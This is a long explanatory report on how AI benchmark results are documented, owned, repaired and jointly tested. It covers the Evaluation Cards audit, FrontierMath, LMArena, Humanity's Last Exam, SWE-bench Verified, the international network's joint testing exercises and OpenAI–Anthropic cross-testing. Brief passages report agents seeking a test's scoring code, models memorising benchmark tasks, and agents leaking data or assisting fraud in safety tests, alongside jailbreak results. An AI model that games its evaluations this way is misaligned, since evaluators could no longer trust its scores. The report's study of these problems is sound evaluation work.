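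Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three. One comparison makes Gemini look better than it should, because the experts had taken the harder virology format. Even so, the report showed only that Gemini was somewhat better than the previous model, which is much less worrying than being as good as an expert.

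These were among the most detailed reports available in spring 2025, so they probably make the industry look better than it was. They are also old now, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was already improving. The grades involve judgement. Two people independently assessed most of the tests, and the companies could object, but the assessors had also written the standard.

### An audit of 100,000 results

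Evaluation Cards allows a much broader but shallower check. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, reported by 30 organisations. The results came from testing software, public leaderboards and volunteers.

Their software first matches different names for the same thing, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4". It then records exactly which test, metric and source each score refers to. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH" refers to the accuracy that Artificial Analysis reported for the advanced part of a 500-question version. Another "MATH" score may come from different questions. With these details recorded, the software can check what is missing and whether organisations agree.

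| Question | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone repeat the test? | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric | 96.5% lack at least one basic setting |
| Is the benchmark documented? | 635 benchmarks | The median has 10.7% of 28 fields filled in |
| Has anyone else reported a result? | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark | 98.2% have only one reporting party |
| Do different organisations agree? | 181 groups of scores for the same model and metric | 94 groups (51.9%) differ by more than 5% of the scale |

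For ordinary tests, the first check covers only two settings, the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. The temperature was missing from 93.9% of combinations and the maximum length from 95.6%. For tests of agents, the check also covers the name of the testing software, the agent's plan and its limits. No agent result included the plan or the limits.

In 180 cases where both a developer and a third party had reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the third parties' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

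### How far to trust the audit

A missing field doesn't prove that the test was bad, or even that the tester kept the setting secret, because the audit covers only what reached its database. A developer may have printed the temperature in a PDF that nobody converted, and testers can't set a temperature on some models. But a result can pass the check without being repeatable, since the prompt isn't one of the two required settings. On its website, the coalition now asks developers for more details, including the reasoning budget, the version of the testing software and the number of attempts.

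The median documentation figure of 10.7%, or 3 fields out of 28, is weak evidence about how well designers document their work. It mainly reflects how many benchmarks were covered by a separate program that writes cards from benchmark papers and websites. Most of the other fields come from these cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one, so the median benchmark had none. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, documentation was 93% complete for those with cards and 11% for the rest.

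The figure for disagreement also needs care, because Reuel and colleagues give a second one. Scores diverged for only 7.2% of the model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporting party. The most likely explanation for the gap between the two figures is that most of these pairs had no two scores on the same metric to compare. For MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the paper mentions 6 models with divergent scores, while a screenshot of the website shows 82 out of 172. The count clearly depends on how the software groups results.

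The 5% threshold is the same for every test and ignores sampling error. On a test of 30 questions, two answers are worth 6.7 points, so two runs of the same model can easily differ by more than the threshold. On a test of 12,000 questions, a gap of 4 points is far too large to be chance, but the audit counts it as agreement. A benchmark reported by seven organisations is also more likely to exceed the threshold than one reported by two, because the audit compares the highest score with the lowest.

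Some scores that seem to disagree may be for different models, benchmarks or metrics. In samples of 200 names each, the software correctly matched 98.3% of models, 77.4% of benchmarks and 86.7% of metrics. If the errors are independent, it will match all three correctly only about 66% of the time. One of the paper's examples is Llama 3.2, with MMLU-Pro scores of 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several very different sizes, so the scores may be for two different models. QwQ-32B has MMLU-Pro scores of 76.4, 70.4 and 12.0 from three sources. The last is close to what guessing would achieve on ten-option questions, which suggests a broken setup or a different scoring scale.

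The finding that 98.2% of pairs have a single reporting party is harder to attribute to flaws in the data. The database is incomplete, and name errors can split one benchmark into two, which makes outside confirmation look rarer than it is. But these problems would have to be enormous to change the conclusion that readers must rely on one organisation for nearly every published score in the collection.

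### The same result, recorded twice

Suppose a developer tests an invented model called Heron 2 on GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The bare result is:

*Heron 2: 93% on GPQA Diamond.*

A fuller record might look like this.

| Field | Entry | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Measures science knowledge, for people choosing a research assistant; not evidence about weapons risk | Decide whether the score is relevant |
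| Tester | The developer; nobody else has repeated the test | Decide whether to ask for an independent run |
| Model | Version of 14 October 2026, as released, with safeguards on | Check that this is the version they use |
| Test | All 198 questions, four choices each | Find comparable results; see that guessing would score about 25% |
| Prompt | Question and choices, no worked examples; full text linked | Repeat the test or try other wordings |
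| Settings | Temperature 1.0; high reasoning effort; up to 32,000 tokens per answer; no tools | Repeat the test; ask whether cheaper settings would do as well |
| Runs | Five, with 182 to 186 correct answers and an average of 184 | See that 93% isn't the best of many tries |
| Scoring | A program reads the chosen letter; code and version linked | Look for marking errors |
| Refusals | Three per run, counted as wrong | Work out the score without them (184 of 195, or 94%) |
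| Uncertainty | 95% interval of about 88% to 96% for similar questions | Avoid reading much into a rival's 91% |
| Comparison | The previous model averaged 176 correct with the same settings; no human baseline | Judge the improvement; see that the record supports no claim about experts |
| Training overlap | The developer found six of the questions in its training data; the model got all six right | Work out the score without them (178 of 192, or 92.7%) |
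| Limits | English only; multiple choice | Avoid applying the score to other languages or to laboratory work |

The extra fields are most useful when results conflict. Suppose an independent laboratory reports 87% for Heron 2. A reader could only guess from the scores alone which one is right, but the full records might show that the laboratory allowed 4,000 tokens per answer instead of 32,000, and that 12 answers stopped before the model had chosen a letter. Those 12 answers would account for the whole 6-point gap. Both scores would be correct, and a customer who plans to use short answers should expect the lower one.

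Even a simple field, such as the description of the test set, can be wrong. In a worked example by Reuel and colleagues, the software attaches a description of the full 448-question GPQA set to a score on the 198-question version. Anyone who used the larger number to calculate the standard error of Heron 2's score would get 1.2 points instead of 1.8.

Thirteen rows are too many for some readers, so the Evaluation Cards website presents each record in two ways. Researchers see the names of missing settings. Policy staff told interviewers that they had little time for technical details, so they see a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Both versions use the same data, so a reader of the short one can check it against the long one.

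A record should also include the reason for any empty field, because a blank or an "N.A." could mean "we didn't do this", "we don't know" or "we can't publish this". Under STREAM, a developer that ran no tests under alternative conditions can still earn full credit by saying so and giving the reason.

### Who does the work

Developers often write model reports in a hurry before a release, and STREAM adds to the work. A developer with six biology benchmarks could face up to 18 criteria for each test and 5 for the whole report, for a total of up to 113 answers. Some answers are the same for every test, and McCaslin and colleagues found that they could meet many criteria in a few sentences. They also supply a three-page template and suggest that outside testers fill in the parts they know best. Nobody seems to have measured how long the reporting takes, though Dhar and colleagues want future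 studies to do so.

The audit suggests which parts of a record people would leave empty if filling them in were voluntary. Every benchmark record had a score and a score type, which people can hardly leave out, but none linked to a preregistered plan. Reuel and colleagues note that earlier documentation forms, which people had to fill in by hand, never caught on widely.

Reporting the settings takes too little work to justify leaving them out. Testing software already has the temperature, output limit and model name when it runs, so it can export them with almost no extra effort. Developers should let software fill in these fields and spend their own time on the ones that need thought, such as what the score means and what would have changed the conclusion.

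### Complete forms and bad tests

A developer can fill in every documentation field for a test with a faulty answer key. Reuel and colleagues expect some companies to present a high completeness score as proof of quality, and admit that they can't fully prevent this. They don't grade or rank benchmarks by completeness, but they publish a score between 0 and 1 for each one, and people will probably use those scores to rank benchmarks anyway.

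McCaslin and colleagues tried to make it harder for developers to give empty responses. They ask about the qualifications of the people who wrote a test's answers and whether anyone else checked those answers, rather than asking how the developer made the test. A developer could still lie, but a statement about its commitment to rigour wouldn't satisfy the criterion.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), the country's AI safety institute supports templates but warns that overly rigid ones could encourage gaming or limit innovation. That is a good reason to keep a free-text field for limitations and to avoid treating the number of completed fields as a target.

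A better defence of reporting forms is that they make bad tests easier to catch. Because OpenAI disclosed the answer format, outsiders could work out why o1 and o3 tied on the virology test. If it had published only the two scores, the tie would have looked like evidence that the models were equally capable.

### What to keep back

Some details shouldn't be public, including working jailbreaks, held-out test items and dangerous questions about weapons. Developers also have commercial reasons to protect their prompting methods.

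The usual answer is tiered disclosure, which gives different audiences different details. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the model's developer. For an outside test of virology knowledge, the tiers might work like this.

| Detail | Public | Trusted body | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, uncertainty and number of questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
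| Sample question | With dangerous parts removed | In full | In full |
| Held-out questions | No | Yes | No |
| Working jailbreak | Only that one exists and how serious it is | Yes | Yes, to repair it |
| The developer's own prompting methods | In outline | Yes | Already has them |

The developer needs the jailbreak but mustn't see the held-out questions, so it can't simply have the highest level of access. How many questions to hold back is still unsettled. The Canadian institute thinks it has to be a large share, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training.

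Under STREAM, a developer can leave out a sensitive detail without losing credit if it shares that detail with an independent body and the body makes a statement about it in the model report. Readers would learn a lot from a specific statement, such as "We read all 33 questions and the prompts, and consider the elicitation comparable to our own", but almost nothing from "We reviewed the evaluation". The statement would be even more useful if the reviewer also disclosed who paid for the work and whether the company could edit the statement.

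Tiered disclosure can also become a cover for ordinary secrecy. Few people can check whether a detail is really dangerous, so a company may cite security when it wants to keep the detail from competitors. A developer should therefore give a separate reason for each omission, and the outside body should confirm it. Security will hardly ever justify omitting the sampling temperature or the number of questions.

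## Owning, funding and maintaining a shared benchmark

A group that agrees on a shared benchmark also has to agree on who will keep the held-out questions, decide which outsiders may see them, and fix the ones that turn out to be wrong. Four well-known benchmarks started without clear rules for at least one of these jobs, and all four later ran into public disputes or needed large repairs.

### Who pays and who owns the questions

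FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems written by professional mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index described earlier, announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI.

OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It could read the problems and their solutions, apart from a holdout set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch's contract required OpenAI's permission before it named the company in public, and OpenAI gave that permission only ahead of announcing o3, a model that set a record on the benchmark. Epoch then disclosed the funding, but it didn't explain who owned the problems and who could read them until it published the clarification.

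Many of the mathematicians hadn't known these details, although the contract would have allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring their work. Epoch conceded in the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that it should have insisted on openness with contributors. It also said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

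Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported the o3 score accurately, but he wrote that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused the problems. Even so, for a while OpenAI both owned the test and held the record on it, and readers had no independent way to check the score.

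Epoch had approached several other potential funders first, and problems this hard are expensive, so refusing developers' money might have left it without a benchmark. Grants from governments and foundations limit developers' influence, but they are easier to get for a new benchmark than for years of repairs to an old one. Fees from the companies being tested give the owner a reason to please them. When grants fall short, pooling money from several developers is probably the best compromise. If ten companies each pay a tenth of the budget, one that dislikes its score can leave without ending the benchmark.

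OpenAI owns its FrontierMath problems, so Epoch needs written permission to share them. A government institute that wanted to repeat the test would need permission from one of the companies it was testing. But Epoch kept the right to test any model on the problems and publish the results. Other benchmark owners should keep both this right and ownership, since a company can fund a benchmark without owning it.

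### Who sees the questions

| Arrangement | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is public | Anyone can check the answers and repeat the test | Developers may train on it, even by accident |
| Questions are public, answers are hidden | Outsiders can judge whether the questions are relevant | People or models can work out the answers |
| A sample is public, the rest is hidden | Outsiders can check the quality of the sample | The sample may not be typical |
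| Everything is hidden | Training on the questions is hardest | Readers have to trust the owner |

Benchmarks have gone wrong both when fully public and when almost entirely hidden. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, is fully public, and every leading model that OpenAI checked had memorised parts of it. Only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems are public. In 2026 Epoch had to correct or remove 42% of the problems, and thousands of mathematicians would probably have found the mistakes sooner if they had been able to read the problems.

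A public sample is a good compromise if it is large enough. If outside experts check 12 randomly chosen questions and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 22% of all the questions are faulty, by the calculation used earlier for failed attacks. With 109 questions and no mistakes, the limit falls to about 3%. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of easy tasks that models still sometimes fail, made about 20% of its 544 prompts public, or roughly 109, spread across its categories. Google DeepMind holds the other 80% and has its own models on the leaderboard, so rivals still have reason to want an outside organization to hold them.

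Published questions shouldn't count towards the official score. Artificial Analysis removed 600 questions from its test of factual knowledge because it had published them with the first version.

An owner can also use hidden questions to find out whether a developer has benefited from seeing the others. If a model does much better on the 250 problems that its developer could read than on 50 that it couldn't, something is wrong. But 50 problems can reveal only a large advantage. For a model that solves about half of each set, the standard error of the gap is

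√(0.25/250 + 0.25/50) = 7.7 points

so the gap has to exceed about 15 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. OpenAI also receives the statements of the 50 holdout problems, though not the solutions. This stops it from training on the official solutions, but in principle a company could pay mathematicians to solve the problems.

Outsiders usually reach a closed model through its developer's computers, so the developer receives every question the first time anyone runs the benchmark on that model. A benchmark owner can ask the developer to delete this traffic, replace some of the questions every year, or put evaluators inside the company. None of these measures is foolproof. In July 2026, AI agents taking a test went looking for how it was scored, so owners also have to protect answer keys and grading code from the models.

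### Who may submit models, and how often

LMArena began as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer, so there is no answer key to leak. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the gap between their ratings. On LMArena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

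In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that LMArena let a small group of preferred developers test several models in private and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard, so they also had an interest in how it was run.

Picking the best of several variants inflates a score by luck, just as picking the best of several prompts does. Suppose a developer has ten variants of a model, all with a true score of 70 on some benchmark. Each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The ten scores will average about 70, but the highest of ten normally distributed scores lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

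70 + 1.54 × 2 ≈ 73

A developer that publishes only this score gains 3 points without improving anything. A rival that tests one equally good model will score 70 on average and look worse. Testing two variants would add about 1.1 points, and testing fifty would add 4.5.

As with prompts, a retest on new questions removes the inflation. In practice, some variants really are better than others. If the true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten measured scores is about 4.4 points above the mean, and on average half of that lead is real. Private testing is therefore a sensible way to choose a model, but the published score should come from a second test.

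In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, testing ten variants raised the highest rating by about 100 points. Choosing the best of ten normally distributed ratings would produce a gain that large only if their standard deviation were about 65 points. Voting noise is much smaller than that for a model with thousands of votes, so most of such a gain would have to come from real differences in how much voters like each variant. The researchers also entered variants on the live site and found that multiple submissions helped even when the models were identical or nearly so, which means chance plays some part.

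LMArena rejected the criticism. It said it had published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024, that it invited every developer to submit more models, and that it made no sense to show scores for models the public couldn't use. The last point is fair, but LMArena could have published how many variants each developer had tested without listing their scores, so that readers could judge how much selection had taken place. An open invitation also doesn't help a small laboratory that has only one model to submit.

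The same month, Meta advertised a high LMArena rating for Llama 4 Maverick. The rating came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. LMArena changed its rules afterwards.

A stricter owner could test only released models and choose them itself, which would remove most opportunities for developers to select favorable results. But developers would get no early warning of a problem, and the results would arrive too late to include in the model report. It seems better to allow every developer the same small number of private tests, say three per release, and then run the official test once, on new questions, with the exact version that customers will get.

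### Correcting mistakes

The non-profit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, organised Humanity's Last Exam, the hard academic test discussed earlier. The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) lists the contributors. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts from 50 countries wrote the questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes.

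In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*, reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The 321 questions make up about 13% of the exam, so the result provides little evidence about other subjects, such as mathematics.

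According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the errors arose partly because reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully. The organisers made this worse by accepting only questions that leading models got wrong, since a model nearly always "fails" a question with a wrong answer key.

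Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which (5%) have a wrong answer key. The models fail all 50, along with 190 (20%) of the 950 sound questions. The organisers keep only the 240 questions that the models failed, so 50 of the 240, or 21%, are faulty, which is about four times the original error rate. Any benchmark that selects questions this way needs a much more careful review after filtering than before it.

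Several groups then published repaired versions. FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a verified and revised edition by researchers at Alibaba and its Qwen team, which develops models tested on the exam. The original organisers produced HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. A score reported for "Humanity's Last Exam" could now come from any of four sets of questions.

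Readers can't compare scores even between the two official sets. Artificial Analysis runs the 2,158 text-only questions of the original exam, but its HLE-Diamond test includes 272 questions with images. A model that can't read images gets only the text of those questions, and they still count toward its score. If it answers 70% of the other 728 correctly and none of the 272, it scores 51%.

Epoch handled its repair of FrontierMath better. On 11 May 2026 it posted a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, saying that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that people were checking them. The repaired version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. The old version is still available, so anyone can see how much the repair changed a model's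 score.

A review can favour some models if it covers only the questions they failed. Engineers working for OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Choosing tasks this way was efficient for finding tests that reject correct solutions but poor for finding tests that accept wrong ones, because o3 would have passed those. If an owner corrects only the tests that reject correct solutions, scores can only rise, and they will rise most for models that fail the same tasks as o3. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the questions that models get right.

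### Retiring a benchmark

University researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023, using problems that programmers had already fixed in 12 public software projects. A model passes a task if its code passes the project's tests, which the model can't see. Some of these tests were unfair, so OpenAI paid engineers to review 1,699 tasks, kept 500, and released them as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI also used such tasks in its safety policy to judge whether a model could act dangerously on its own, according to its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

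OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI audited 138 tasks to find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible. It found that 35.5% of these tasks had tests that required unnecessary details. One test required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. Another 18.8% of the tasks had tests for features that the description left out.

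The benchmark has 82 flawed tasks, 16.4% of the total. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, so by early 2026 there was hardly any room left for improvement. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the previous six months of progress. In one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the task didn't ask for and that a later version of the software had introduced.

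OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models, including one each from Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorised. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one task's problem and solution when given only the task's number. The examples are convincing, but OpenAI didn't publish how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorised, so readers can't tell how much contamination raised the scores.

The company recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found less contamination. It had helped create the old test, competed on it and then decided when to abandon it. A rival with a higher score might have objected to that decision, but the published audit at least let outsiders check the reasons for it.

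OpenAI couldn't retire the benchmark for everyone. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* still lists it with the label "Flawed", using the 484 tasks that work on Epoch's computers. This is a reasonable way to preserve old results, but it also lets a developer keep quoting a high score from the test. A product builder may not know that others have stopped using it.

Maintainers can retire a test gradually or all at once. When Artificial Analysis updated the physics benchmark CritPt, it dropped 30 of the 70 problems from its main index because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. It still runs all 70 and reports the result separately. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, from the index because it was saturated, and gave more weight to tests with hidden questions.

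Retiring a benchmark on a fixed date is simple, but Akhtar and colleagues found that age alone predicts saturation poorly, so a fixed date would remove some useful tests and keep some useless ones. A committee can weigh all the evidence, though its members may work for companies that are doing well on the old test. The owner could instead announce in advance what will trigger retirement, such as the top five models being statistically tied for six months. A committee would then decide only on contamination and other evidence that is hard to quantify. At least one generation of models should take both the old and new tests, because the method of linking scores described earlier requires it.

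### Choosing an owner

The table compares five kinds of owner. Individual organisations will differ.

| Owner | Independence | Speed | Money | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer | Weak, because it competes on its own test | Fast | Plenty, as long as the test is useful to the company | Low among rivals |
| A university group | Good, unless developers fund it | Fast at first, slower once the original researchers leave | Mostly short grants | High among researchers, less so with regulators |
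| An industry consortium | Moderate; members watch each other but may all prefer an easy test | Moderate | Membership fees and staff time | Fairly broad, though fees can exclude small groups |
| A government institute | Good towards developers, weaker towards its own government | Moderate | A public budget, which can change after an election | High at home, lower abroad |
| A standards body | Moderate; many interests, but companies supply much of the expertise | Slow, often several years | Members' time and sales of standards | High, with formal votes for many countries |

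AILuminate, the chatbot safety test from MLCommons, is the main example of a consortium's suite. Epoch AI, a non-profit, doesn't fit any of the rows, but it resembles a university group with permanent staff.

A benchmark's owners can also change. LMArena's founders turned their university project into a company in 2025 and raised $100 million from investors. In June that year, Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI, a co-owner of Humanity's Last Exam, and hired Scale's chief executive. Developers that had accepted these benchmarks as independent could reasonably have wanted to review their ownership and funding.

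Legitimacy also depends on whose languages and problems the test covers. The Artificial Analysis index is mainly in English. Artificial Analysis also publishes a multilingual index, with about 400 questions in each of 16 languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese, but does not count it in the main score. A shared suite needs to report each language separately because an average can hide low scores. A model that scored 90 in 14 of those languages and 50 in the other two would average 85.

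People in the countries concerned have to write some of the questions, because a medical question that assumes an American hospital still assumes one after it is translated into Swahili. The benchmark's owner has to pay these writers, and their countries need votes on which tests to include. Standards bodies formally offer such votes, but a country that can't spare an expert for years of meetings gets little use from its vote. Government testing institutes exist mostly in richer countries, so giving them ownership of the benchmark would leave out much of the world unless they shared control.

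None of the five is good at everything, so it makes sense to divide the work. A consortium with academic and civil-society members, or an independent non-profit, could own the suite and update it quickly. Government institutes from several countries could keep the hidden questions and run the official tests. A standards body could write the procedure for changing and reporting the tests, which changes slowly enough that the body's slow pace wouldn't matter. The main argument against this arrangement is that the three organisations can block one another, so the owner should be able to withdraw a faulty question immediately and ask for approval afterwards.

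### A charter for a shared benchmark

The owner should publish a charter before anyone writes a question. Each row covers something that the charter should settle.

| Subject | What the charter should contain |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The claims that the benchmark can support, and uses that the owner advises against |
| Ownership | Who owns the questions, answers and name; who takes over if the owner closes or a developer buys a stake in it |
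| Funding | Every funder and amount; the largest share that one developer may pay; the owner's right to publish any result without a funder's consent |
| Contributors | Their pay, and a description of the funding and access that they receive before they start |
| Access | A public list of organisations that can read hidden questions or answers; a written ban on training; the size of the public sample |
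| Security | Where the answer keys and grading code are; how soon developers must delete test traffic |
| Submissions | Who may submit models; an equal limit on private tests; publication of the number used; an official run on fresh questions with the released version |
| Languages | Which languages and regions the test covers; who writes those questions; a separate score for each language |
| Corrections | How anyone can report a mistake; a deadline for the first reply; who decides; version numbers and new scores for old models |
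| Audits | A yearly check of randomly chosen questions, including ones that models got right |
| Conflicts of interest | No vote for people whose employer has a model or money at stake in the decision |
| Retirement | A measurable trigger; the length of the overlap with the next test; an archive of old versions and results |
| Appeals | Someone outside the owner who hears complaints, with a published decision |

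## Joint testing by laboratories, academics and governments

A charter settles who owns a benchmark, but no single group has everything needed to run it. Developers have the unreleased models, the training records and the logs. Academics know the methods and can usually publish unfavourable results without losing customers. Governments have classified information about weapons, staff who speak languages that developers neglect and, in the EU, the legal power to demand access. Since 2024 these groups have tried several ways of testing together.

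### The International Network

Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's agenda at first covered AI-generated content and risk assessment as well as joint testing.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and agreed to change the group's mandate and rename it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (CADE Project's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*). The UK took over as coordinator (Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*).

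The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. The narrower focus has a practical advantage, because governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on how to calculate a confidence interval. But the Network now says less about how much risk is acceptable, and the thresholds in model reports depend on that. In February 2026 NIST, which houses the American institute, said the institute would keep advocating in the Network for US interests as well as for "gold-standard measurement science". Those two aims could conflict if an American model did poorly in a joint test.

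### Three joint exercises

The Network's members have published three joint tests, each more complicated than the one before.

| Exercise | Models | Languages | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Several | Academic knowledge; invented facts in answers about a supplied text; multilingual ability |
| February 2025 | Two open-weight models | Ten, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu | Responses to requests involving crime, privacy and intellectual property; resistance to jailbreaks |
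| July 2025 | Two models as agents and two as graders; two more for cybersecurity | Nine, in the part on leaks and fraud | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud, and cybersecurity tasks |

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise. They chose a downloadable model so that every participant could run it without asking the developer for anything. They concluded that small changes in method can greatly affect the results.

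Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second joint testing exercise, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts, then compared an automated grader's marks with those of people who spoke each language. Safeguards and the grader's reliability both varied with the language and the type of harm. Literal translation often wasn't enough, because a prompt about a local crime or law has to make sense to people who live there.

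The third exercise produced the most detailed evidence. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two strands. In Singapore's strand, the participants gave agents about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools and checked whether the agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud. France and Kenya wrote extra tasks, and six countries translated the material and marked the results. They had to settle questions that never come up in a chat test, such as whether to translate a tool's name.

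English prompts had a pass rate of about 40%, only slightly better than other languages overall and worse in some categories. The best pass rate in any language was about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other, compared with best rates of around 99% in the earlier chat exercise. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the difference is not a measured drop, but it suggests that a model that refuses a bad request in conversation may still carry it out when it has tools.

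Grading was a bigger problem than translation. The two grading models disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time, and in most languages they were too lenient. If people pass 40% of an agent's runs and the grader disagrees with them on 23% of all runs, always in the agent's favour, the measured pass rate will be 63%.

### The same test in different hands

The cybersecurity strand came closest to a true replication. Teams from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two public benchmarks on the same two models. They agreed on a baseline of temperature 0.7, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then each team changed different settings.

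One model got worse as the temperature rose, while the other hardly changed. Suppose the first scores 30% at a low temperature and 24% at a high one, and the second scores 27% at both. An institute that tests at the low temperature will report that the first model is better, and one that tests at the high temperature will report that the second is, though neither has made a mistake. They would discover why their results differ only by comparing settings, and most published results leave the temperature out.

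Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, because one model gave up early and the other continued without making much progress. UK AISI warns that more capable models might use the extra tokens better, and I expect most of the agents released since then would. The models also ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have lowered the scores.

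The participants acknowledged that the exercise covered few models and few variations and had little statistical power. They aimed to study methods rather than rank models, and gave the models anonymous labels. This probably made it easier for governments to cooperate, but developers can't cite the results in model reports and customers can't use them.

The United States is missing from the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises, although most leading developers are American. The lists name nine participants, but Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* gives the number of countries as ten. In 2026 the Network turned to guidance. AISI's account of the July meeting in Seoul describes a best-practice document, several essays and some new tools, but does not mention a fourth exercise.

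### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

Developers have also run similar tests without governments. In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings that August. They used the normal programming interfaces, with some outer safeguards relaxed so that they could see how the models themselves behaved. Neither company gave the other its model weights or training data.

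OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It found that they were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override those instructions, but that jailbreaks worked on them more often than on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in most respects, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to cooperate with misuse. Both companies published results in which a rival's models did better than their own, which is some evidence of good faith.

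In OpenAI's tests of how often models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but were also wrong more often, so the results don't settle which models are better.

| Out of 100 questions | Refused | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| Willing model | 10 | 45 | 45 |

The more cautious model gives a third as many wrong answers as the other, but also a third as many right ones. Both models are right half the time when they answer. A company can make either model look better by choosing whether to report right or wrong answers, so the two developers would have needed to agree in advance on how to count a refusal.

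Anthropic cautioned against treating the exercise as an exact comparison, partly because each company knew its own models much better than the other's. A team that has spent months building tests around Claude has already seen most of the ways Claude misunderstands them and fixed the tests, but a new model may misunderstand them in ways that look like bad behaviour. The companies also used different tests, so their results can't be compared directly. If they had exchanged tests as well as models, each could have run both sets on all the models, and any disagreement between their results would have pointed to a difference in method.

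The arrangement depended entirely on goodwill. At about the same time, Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking the terms of service and cut off its general access to Claude, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. The exchange of loss curves in late 2026 was also voluntary.

### Evaluators inside the companies

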